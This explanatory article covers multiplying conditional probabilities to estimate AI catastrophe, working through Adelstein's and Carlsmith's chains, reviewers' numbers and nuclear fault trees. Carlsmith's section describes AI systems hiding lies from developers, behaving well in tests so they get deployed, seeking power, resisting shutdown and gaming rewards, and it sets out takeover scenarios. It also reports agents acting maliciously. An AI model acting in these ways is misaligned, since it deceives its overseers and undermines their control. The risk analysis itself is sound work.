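# Estimating the Probability of AI Catastrophe by Multiplying Conditional Steps

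## What a chain of conditional steps is

A chain estimate assigns a probability to an event that has never happened. The forecaster splits the event into steps that would all have to occur, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have occurred, and multiplies the probabilities. Nuclear engineers developed the technique and draw their chains as branching trees. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to estimate the chance that AI kills or permanently overpowers humanity.

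Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, produced a short one. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title is also its thesis. The "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at practically everything. Adelstein listed five things that might save humanity and guessed how likely each was. Turned around, so that each line is a step towards catastrophe, his guesses look like this:

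| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near-disaster leads people to shut the AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

Adelstein defended the result in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, a February 2026 episode of the AI risk podcast Doom Debates. He counts as an optimist among people who study the subject, but he still thinks a one-in-forty risk is insanely high.

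Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so, and it can occur without malice. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system that is penalized by its developers for lying and may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Disempowerment means that humans collectively lose control of their future to one or more AI systems. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world goes even though no single human rules it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, so permanent disempowerment could qualify even if nobody died.

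### What a p(doom) figure refers to

Adelstein calls his 2.6% a p(doom), the AI industry's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Many such figures are not calculated from a chain of conditional steps. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has put the number at 10% to 20%, and told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

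People also disagree about what counts as doom. Axios noted that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction alone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. The definition matters for Adelstein's total of 2.6%, which covers only misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. He puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so his estimate of the combined risk is about four times as high.

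The estimate also needs a deadline. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock remedied vague forecasts by tying each one to an objective measure and a date. The date is easily misreported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes the post but gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines later.

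The choice of end date can change such a probability a lot. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, cites a 2026 survey of superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their median probability that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, which is 24 times the 2030 figure.

Conditions cause the most confusion because speakers so often leave them unstated. The blog post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several readings of the term, including death by AI within 5 to 10 years, death by AI within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it does. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does, can honestly report a p(doom) of 20% (overall) or 40% (conditional on arrival). *The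 Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and also as putting "the existential threat" at more than 50%. Hinton may have changed position between the two remarks or may have been answering two different questions, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

Robins still defends the term, arguing that a word with a narrow and a broad meaning is useful if speakers specify which they intend. Writing out a chain encourages speakers to be specific but doesn't force them to. Adelstein's chain, for example, has an outcome and explicit conditions but no date, while Carlsmith put "By 2070" at the start of the whole argument.

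### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. Counting makes the idea concrete. Take 1,000 equally likely futures, of which 900 contain superintelligence, and suppose that ordinary training fails to align it in 270 of those 900. The conditional probability of that failure is 270 out of 900, or 30%. The 100 futures without superintelligence drop out of the count. In general, whenever P(A) is above zero:

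P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). To bring in another event, C, treat "A and B" as one event and repeat the move:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

By the chain rule, the probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). Each further step adds one factor, its probability given all the steps before it. The rule is exact because it follows from the definition of conditional probability alone. It holds even if the steps are not independent, meaning that learning A changes the probability of B. Taking the steps in another order, as in P(B) × P(A | B), gives the same product from different factors. Forecasters usually go in order of time because the questions are easier to think about that way.

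Multiplying P(A) × P(B) × P(C), with each probability judged on its own, gives the right answer when the steps are independent, but steps towards an AI catastrophe seldom are. Suppose alignment has a 70% chance of being easy and a 30% chance of being hard. Ordinary training works if alignment is easy and fails if it is hard. More sophisticated methods fail 10% of the time in the easy case and 60% of the time in the hard one. A forecaster who considers the sophisticated methods in isolation will estimate that they fail 25% of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25), and that the chance of both approaches failing is 30% × 25%, or 7.5%. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment must be hard, so the sophisticated methods have a 60% chance of failing. The correct calculation uses this conditional probability, which gives 30% × 60%, or 18%.

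Here, multiplying the probabilities of each failure in isolation gives less than half the true probability, because the failures tend to occur together. This method can also give too high a result, for example if an early failure alarmed governments into acting and made later failures less likely.

Adelstein states that each of his probabilities assumes the other ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. His 30% for the sophisticated methods is therefore a guess about a world in which ordinary training has already failed, as the rule requires. Max Harms, who shares the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares, objects in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that a forecaster can call a number conditional without having really imagined the condition. The rule still holds, but a reader can't tell from the arithmetic whether a given 30% is a conditional guess or an unconditional one with the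 wrong label.

### AND, OR and how fast products shrink

The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen, which is an AND combination. If any one of them would be enough, the combination is an OR. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk model conjunctive if it uses an AND and disjunctive if it uses an OR. An AND is at most as probable as its least likely member, and an OR is at least as probable as its most likely member.

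The easiest way to calculate an OR is to work out the chance that nothing on the list happens and subtract it from one:

P(at least one of A, B, C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B | not A) × P(not C | not A and not B)

The subtracted part is the probability that none of the events happens, again calculated with the chain rule. For *n* independent events that each have probability *p*, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if each of five independent routes has a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

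Any AND can be rewritten using an OR of opposites, as a commenter on Harms's reply pointed out by citing De Morgan's laws of logic. Adelstein gives a 2.6% chance that all five steps in his chain occur, which is equivalent to a 97.4% chance that at least one of his five ways out works. Real disasters can mix the two forms, so that one happens if A and B are both true, or if C is. Adelstein's full view of AI has this form, with the five-step chain as one route to ruin and the other routes, at about 8%, as alternatives.

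Products shrink quickly even when every factor is high. The table gives the result when all the steps have the same probability:

| Each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

Adelstein uses the five-step figures for 90% and 80% to argue, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that someone who finds each stage of their argument likely should still not be nearly certain of the conclusion. For a ten-step chain to end above 50%, its steps have to average more than 93%. How demanding that is depends on the steps, since a late step can be close to certain once the earlier ones have happened.

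### Why forecasters break the question up

Two people who put the risk at 3% and 95% learn little from comparing totals, but if both have broken their estimates into steps, they can see which steps they disagree on. On Adelstein's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares give ordinary training roughly no chance of producing aligned superintelligence, while he gives it 70%. Using their figure in his second step, and leaving the others unchanged, raises his total from 2.6% to 8.6%. This disagreement therefore explains only a small part of the gap between his total and near-certainty, and the rest must come from the other steps. Carlsmith gave numbers for much the same reason. He preferred them to phrases like "significant risk" for "facilitating productive disagreement", but warned readers to hold them very lightly.

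Decomposing also brings out assumptions that people can skip when they give a single number. *Are we locked into P(doom)* describes an attempt to draw the possibilities as a tree, starting from three necessary conditions for AI to cause existential harm. Each attempt at a finer breakdown raised questions of definition, such as what counts as a goal, whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people is misaligned, and which capabilities make a system dangerous. Someone who estimates the total by feel also assumes answers to these questions, probably without noticing.

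A forecaster who uses a chain can revise a single step when new evidence affects it. Adelstein raised the last step in his chain from 70% to 80% after learning that an AI model could probably run on a personal computer, which moved the total from 2.3% to 2.6%. In August 2026, Robins revisited a longer list of claims, a year after first assigning probabilities to them. Robins now thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive soon and intelligence was less likely to bring moral goodness with it, but also that humans were more likely to catch a rogue system in time. Together, these changes raised the result from 37.5% to 42.2%. Robins's headline figure rose far more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because Robins decided to discount the result less heavily for outside considerations such as the superforecasters' lower estimates. Because the steps were written out, readers could distinguish the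 effect of the new evidence from that of the change in method.

The audience may benefit too. The speaker of the 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, a guide to making one's own estimate, reported that listeners most often said it had helped them feel able to think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others. This feedback is about how listeners felt, so it doesn't show that their estimates improved.

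A forecaster can multiply correctly and still get a badly wrong answer in at least four ways. Listing many stages and giving each a moderate probability can produce a misleadingly low total, an error Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Steps can share causes, so a forecaster who doesn't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened will set the later probabilities too low or too high. The answer can depend on whether the question presents catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires every item on a list. Finally, the list can be wrong. Carlsmith acknowledges that AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if some of his six premises are false, so their product is a lower bound.

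## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, published his estimate in April 2021. He took an argument that already worried him and many colleagues, about AI systems that seek power their designers never meant them to have, and split it into six premises. He left out people's misuse of AI and any misalignment that involves no power-seeking. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

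| Premise, given the ones above | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
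| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### Premises 1 and 2: whether people build the systems

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that serve its objectives, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo does and a thermostat doesn't. It is strategically aware if it understands what would follow from gaining or losing power in the real world. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo isn't strategically aware because it models only the game of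 Go.

Carlsmith set this threshold low so that any dangerous system would meet it, and he accepted that some systems meeting it would pose little threat.

His 65% for premise 1 was a personal forecast, informed by other people's. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 at more than 65%. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast was a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Experts in a 2017 survey were much less consistent. Depending on the wording, their median chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, but for fully automated labor by the same year it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith put little weight on the exact survey figures. The premise is false if the technology fails to arrive by 2070 or costs too much to build. He thought anyone who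 gave the premise less than 10% would be "weirdly confident".

Premise 2 uses "incentive" in a wide sense. If customers want tables, and flammable wood is the only affordable material, then manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants them to be flammable. In the same way, developers have an incentive to build APS systems if planning and strategic awareness come bundled with something people will pay for. Carlsmith thought this might happen because training one general planner could be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, or because these abilities could emerge in training without anyone aiming for them. But his main reason for 80% was that the abilities are directly useful, since running a company or a research program involves choosing actions for their effects in a complicated world.

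The other 20% covers a future in which specialized systems do the work without ever forming an APS system, even collectively. Carlsmith thought that people who say a task requires a particular human faculty have often been wrong. For instance, they might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars drive with very little.

### Premises 3 and 4: whether the systems go wrong

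Premise 3 depends on a distinction between full and practical alignment. A system is fully aligned, in the sense used here, if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways. It is practically aligned if no input it *actually receives* would lead it to do this. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult. Practical alignment is a weaker condition, which developers can also achieve by limiting what a system can do and where they use it.

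The reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any objective. A system with a flawed objective can usually pursue it better with more money and computing power, and can't pursue it at all once someone has switched it off. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives a rudimentary example from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave neither team any direct reward for touching the room's blocks and ramps. Both teams learned to seize them anyway, and the hiders locked the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The experimenters weren't trying to discourage this behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it would be to train away.

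Flawed objectives can arise in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when an AI in a boat race earned points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle the same blocks forever. Or they may reward the right thing and still get the wrong objective. For example, if a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, a system trained to reach the exit may learn to look for green arrows instead, and the mistake would go unnoticed until someone moved the arrow.

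Tests might catch such problems, but a misaligned system that would gain influence by being deployed has a reason to behave well during testing, which could make it look worth deploying. Its owners could also accept a known risk because the system is so profitable, or misjudge how well they can control it.

Carlsmith nevertheless put premise 3 at only 40%. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might largely work. For deception to succeed, a system has to care about what happens after its release, stand to gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for deception. Companies also have reasons to be careful. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. So the premise could be false because practical alignment is manageable, or because misaligned systems look too unreliable to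 release.

Premise 4's threshold of $1 trillion (in 2021 dollars) applies to the total damage from all incidents. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, but far below one estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Carlsmith's 65% assumes that premises 2 and 3 are true, so that tempting but misaligned systems are within reach of many developers, some of them reckless. He compares the temptation to having a laboratory of genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than any human, that will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Anyone who refused to use the chimps would lose to competitors who used them.

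The remaining 35% comes partly from what Carlsmith calls warning shots, in which weaker systems lie, break out of containment or take resources without permission, and humans catch them. He expected a good number of these before anything really costly happened, so premise 4 is true only if people fail to respond adequately to them. He also thought that the misaligned systems might have limited abilities or plan only over short periods, which would reduce the damage, and that developers and governments would have strong incentives to prevent such expensive failures.

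### Premises 5 and 6: whether humanity loses for good

Carlsmith gave a 40% probability that a trillion dollars of damage from AI would lead to the end of human control, a far more extreme outcome. Any system that tried to gain power on this scale would need computing power and money, and probably factories or human workers too. It would also face the defenses of its time, some of them run by other AIs.

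Governments might respond strongly once the damage was obvious. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and the world has largely refrained from cloning humans. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when Carlsmith wrote. He thought correction would be hardest if AI progress was very fast, or if safe systems cost more or did less than unsafe ones, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

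Carlsmith admits that he hadn't thought very much about premise 6. It would be false if the AIs that displaced humanity created a good future themselves, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to value the right things. He doubts that intelligence has this effect, since making an AI more intelligent won't persuade it that it should win at chess if someone programmed it to lose. He accepts that humans might one day be right to share power with AIs, but premise 6 is about humans losing power without choosing to.

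### The total and how far it moves

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. For example, a misaligned system might escape from a laboratory without anyone deciding to deploy it, or someone might build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He called this adjustment unprincipled, and small compared with the uncertainty in the total.

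When Carlsmith entered low-end and high-end values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The range is so wide because multiplication compounds differences in the premises. Six premises at 46% each give a total of about 1%, and six at 86% each give about 40%, though neither value would seem eccentric for a typical premise.

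In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, but he did not revise the six probabilities. Shorter timelines for AI are unlikely to account for the whole change, because raising premise 1 to 100% raises the total to only 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about scenarios outside the premises.

### The same argument in other words

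Carlsmith knew that the way he divided up the argument could affect his estimate, and that arguments with many steps can introduce biases, so he added an appendix with three other versions. One shortens the argument to three premises by dropping the premise about incentives and merging premises 4 to 6. The other two restate the six-premise and three-premise versions so that each premise describes a way of avoiding catastrophe.

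| Version | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% chance of catastrophe |
| Three premises | 65%, 35%, 20% | 4.6% chance of catastrophe |
| Six premises, positive | 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60%, 5% | 95% chance of avoiding it |
| Three premises, positive | 35%, 65%, 80% | 95% chance of avoiding it |

The agreement between these versions is weak evidence that the wording makes no difference. Every number in the positive versions is 100% minus its counterpart in the negative one, so the results had to match. The three-premise version had more room to differ, but Carlsmith says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent throughout and had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He doubted that the exercise did much to protect against bias.

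The numbers are slightly inconsistent. The three-premise version no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers every future the six-premise version does, plus some others. Its total should be at least as high, but it is slightly lower. The gap is trivial next to a range of 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith rounds both totals to 5%. He would have needed to give each version to different people who hadn't seen the others to find out whether the wording matters.

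Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, came closer to an independent check when he put his own numbers into the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%. He later decided he had set premise 4 too low and moved to about 4%. Since he used the same six premises, his result tests Carlsmith's numbers but not the structure of the argument.

### The reviewers' numbers

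Twelve reviewers also gave probabilities, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Five were above Carlsmith's 5% and seven were below it.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Median reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 70% | over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 58% | 80% |
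| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | under 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% | 85% | 98% |
| Total | 5% | 0.00002% | 3% | over 77% |

Some reviewers skipped a premise or answered a slightly different question, so the medians for premises 2 to 6 come from ten or eleven people. The lowest answer to premise 6 may be a misreading. Without that answer, the range is 50% to 98%.

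The reviewers' median probability was at least as high as Carlsmith's for every premise except the last, and the product of the medians is about 9%. But the median of the reviewers' totals is only about 3%, because several reviewers gave one premise a very low probability and others fairly high ones. One anonymous reviewer gave 90% for feasibility, 80% for alignment difficulty and 90% for disempowerment, all well above Carlsmith's estimates, but only 10% for trillion-dollar damage, for a total of 2%. Another gave 95% for trillion-dollar damage and 75% for disempowerment, but only 10% for APS systems being feasible by 2070, and also had a total of about 2%.

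Premises 3 and 5 account for most of the disagreement. The reviewer with the lowest total gave them 0.1% and 0.5%. Replacing only those two numbers with Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise the total by a factor of 32,000, from 0.00002% to 0.7%.

Two less extreme reviewers also differ most on the same two premises. The numbers given by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, multiply to 44%, and those given by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, multiply to 0.4%. The first product is about 108 times the second. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5 to this gap (75% against 15%), disempowerment a factor of 3.2 (95% against 30%) and feasibility a factor of 2.6 (77% against 30%). The other three premises together contribute a factor of 2.6. Kokotajlo gave a higher overall estimate than his product, 65%, because he was wary of the multiple-stage fallacy.

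Nate Soares used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, giving the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. These multiply to 77%, which he said seemed a bit low. He differed most from Carlsmith on the last premise, giving a 95% probability to misaligned systems causing an existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 20%.

That step depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous, and Soares and Carlsmith disagree about this. Soares thinks the main obstacle to building something like lethal, self-spreading nanomachines is the quality of the thinking, and that an AI could arrange the physical work over the internet. He also expects the danger to arrive abruptly, because getting 90% of the way to a working design doesn't give an AI a weapon that is 90% as effective. This would leave humans little time to learn from smaller failures.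 Carlsmith replied that technologies often start crude and improve gradually, as aircraft did after the first flights of a few hundred feet. He was more persuaded by another of Soares's examples, that trained software engineers can achieve things in 100,000 hours that six-year-olds can't in a million.

Soares also objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs every premise to hold, and so did Eli Lifland in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

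### The chain in December 2026

Much of what Carlsmith forecast in his first two premises in 2021 has happened by December 2026. Companies now sell AI agents that plan tasks and carry them out on computers with little supervision. Models trained on vast amounts of online text can explain what money, computing power and a shutdown would mean for a system like themselves. Carlsmith had expected this, noting that such training is a poor way to keep an AI ignorant of its situation.

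Advanced capability is the part of premise 1 that people could still dispute. A system needs to beat the best humans at only some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, and on a plain reading the leading systems already qualify. He also says the system should automate those tasks almost completely, which is a stricter test. But even if current systems fall short, developers have another 44 years before the deadline, so a probability far below 100% is hard to defend.

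The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. They would first have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. This finding is relevant to premise 5, but only to whether disempowerment could happen now, not whether it could happen by 2070. It doesn't count against premise 1, because Carlsmith deliberately defined the systems in that premise to include ones too weak to threaten humanity.

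Premise 2 also looks close to settled. Carlsmith's main doubt was whether planning and strategic awareness would be useful enough for people to want them, and developers are now competing to sell agents. His alternative, an economy that runs on specialized, non-APS systems, looks much less likely than it did in 2021.

Setting both premises to 100% and keeping the others unchanged gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or 9.9%. Setting them to 95% each gives 8.9%, so the remaining doubt about them has little effect on the total. The same update raises some reviewers' totals by a much larger factor. The reviewer who gave feasibility only 10% would go from about 2% to 21%, about twice Carlsmith's updated figure, and Garfinkel would go from 0.4% to 1.7%.

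However, the remaining four numbers should be reconsidered. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 assumed that premises 1 and 2 were true, but not when or how they had become true. It averaged over futures in which APS systems arrive anywhere from the 2020s to the 2060s, and over many ways of building them. He didn't go higher partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems are already here, researchers have had only about five of those years.

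To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that early and late arrival are equally likely, and that premise 3 has a 55% chance of being true after an early arrival and a 25% chance after a late one, for an average of 40%. A forecaster who learns that the systems arrived early should use 55%, which raises the total from 9.9% to 13.6%. Soares thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, since he said he would be much more hopeful if human-level AI came after 2070. An early arrival also gives misaligned systems more years to do damage before the deadline, which affects premises 4 and 5.

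Carlsmith was most pessimistic about alignment if developers kept using machine learning, in which they search for a system that performs well without directly choosing its objectives or understanding how it works. Developers now train the leading systems this way, so the alternatives he was more hopeful about should carry less weight.

Forecasters can also observe how the systems behave. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, much like the rogue agents some people fear. Such incidents would be rare if ordinary training reliably produced practically aligned agents, so they are a reason to raise the probability of premise 3. The size of the increase should depend on how often they happen, which a list of incidents doesn't show. A few bad cases among a great many uses could mean that training mostly works.

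The effect on premise 4 is less clear. These incidents are the kind of warning shots Carlsmith expected, and none has come near $1 trillion in damage. They give developers and governments a chance to respond while the damage is still limited, which would lower the probability. But if developers keep releasing agents with known faults, that would suggest the warnings aren't working. A future decline in incidents would also be ambiguous. Carlsmith points out that more capable systems will better predict which misbehavior humans would catch, so they may produce fewer warning shots whether or not they are better aligned.

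The updated total is sensitive to these judgments. With premises 1 and 2 at 100%, raising premise 3 from 40% to 60% gives a total of 14.8%. Lowering it to 20% gives 4.9%, which cancels the entire increase from setting premises 1 and 2 to 100%.

Carlsmith has since restated his overall view without giving new probabilities for the premises. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's entire future at "significant (read: double-digit)". He added that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for making superintelligence acceptably safe. The new figure has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking AI, so it is compatible with his 2022 estimate of more than 10% by 2070 but doesn't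 directly update it.

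## Event trees and fault trees in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers faced Carlsmith's problem half a century before he did, when they tried to estimate the probability of a meltdown. By 1975, commercial reactors of the main American types had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown. That record would be nearly as likely if the risk of a meltdown were one in 1,000 per reactor-year as if it were one in a million.

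Polling experts had not settled how likely a severe reactor accident was. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at roughly one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

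In October 1975, a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published a far more detailed answer in its *Reactor Safety Study*, often known by its document number, WASH-1400. The study combined two kinds of diagram: event trees, which start from a failure and branch forward through what might happen next, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to its possible causes.

### Forward from a broken pipe

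A reactor core can melt even after the chain reaction has stopped, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat. Water under very high pressure normally carries this heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water blows out, and emergency pumps have to replace it before the fuel melts.

Rasmussen's study used this accident to introduce event trees. The pipe break is the initiating event. Four safeguards follow, in the order they matter: electric power, the emergency cooling system, equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the sealed containment building itself.

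Each safeguard either works or fails, so the full tree has 2⁴ = 16 branches, but some are physically impossible. Nothing else works without electricity, so the eight branches that begin with a power failure collapse into one. A molten core will eventually escape the containment in any case, which removes two more branches and leaves seven.

The study's diagram uses symbols instead of numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the power then fails 0.2% of the time. If the power stays on, the emergency cooling and the radioactivity removal each independently fail 1% of the time. The first row of the table combines the four branches in which the core survives.

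| After the pipe breaks | Does the core melt? | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Power and emergency cooling work | No | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Power works, cooling fails, radioactivity removal works | Yes | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Power works, cooling and radioactivity removal both fail | Yes | about 1 in 10 million |
| Power fails, so everything else fails | Yes | 1 in 500,000 |

Each branch is a chain estimate that starts from the frequency of the pipe break. Only one of these sequences can follow any given break, so the total frequency of a core melt is the sum of the last three rows, about 1 in 83,000. Carlsmith's six premises resemble a single branch of an event tree, whereas a reactor study adds up every important branch the analysts can find.

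The last two rows lead to the worst outcome, a molten core with nothing to remove the radioactivity. An analyst who considered only separate breakdowns of the two systems would expect this once in 10 million reactor-years. A power failure that disables both systems at once is 20 times as likely as two separate breakdowns. Rasmussen's team found that accounting for such links often raised the predicted frequency of an accident significantly, because the failure probability of one system replaced the product of several systems' failure probabilities.

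### Backward from a failed safeguard

A total loss of power to the safety systems is too rare for anyone to measure its probability directly. Engineers therefore use a fault tree to break it into smaller and smaller failures until they reach parts that fail often enough to have statistics.

The safety systems need alternating current to run the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either is enough to lose the system, so the two failures meet at an OR gate. The study gives each an example probability of 0.1%, and adding them gives 0.2%. (The exact answer is very slightly lower because both could fail at once.)

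Alternating current can come from the public grid or from diesel generators at the plant. The supply is lost only if both fail, so the fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate. If the grid is down in 2% of such accidents, and the diesels then fail 5% of the time, the probability of losing both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A cut set is a group of basic failures that together cause the failure at the top of the tree. It is minimal if removing any one member would leave a group that no longer causes it. This tree has two minimal cut sets:

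- the direct current fails
- the grid fails and the diesels fail

Losing both the direct current and the grid would also disable the safety systems, but that cut set isn't minimal because losing the direct current alone is enough. When failures are rare, the probability of the top event is close to the sum of the probabilities of its minimal cut sets. Engineers can also use the minimal cut sets to find weaknesses in a design. A cut set with one member is a single fault that disables the whole system, and adding another diesel generator would not protect against it.

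Most of the data on pumps, valves and other parts came from industries with longer records, such as coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. The team added estimates of mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. For many failure rates, the top of the estimated range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. To see how much this mattered, the team used a Monte Carlo calculation, in which a computer draws a value for each rate from its range, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results measures how uncertain the answer is, provided the tree itself is right.

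### When safeguards fail together

Safety engineers rely heavily on duplicate equipment. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million times.

But the two pumps may contain the same faulty part, or stand in the same room when it floods, or have been serviced by the same careless technician. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several safeguards. The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s, is a simple way to allow for it. It divides each pump's failures into a fraction β that comes from a shared cause and disables both pumps, and a remainder that is independent. If *p* is the probability that one pump fails:

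P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. Both pumps now fail about once in 10,000 times, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the chain rule, the conditional probability that the second pump fails, given that the first has, is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Even a β of 1% makes a joint failure 11 times as likely as under independence.

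If failures are independent, adding a third identical pump greatly reduces the chance of total failure, to one in a billion. Under the simple beta-factor model, it makes almost no difference because the shared cause disables all three pumps. More elaborate versions of the model allow a cause to disable two pumps but not the third. It would be better to spend the money on a pump of a different design in a different room, which reduces β.

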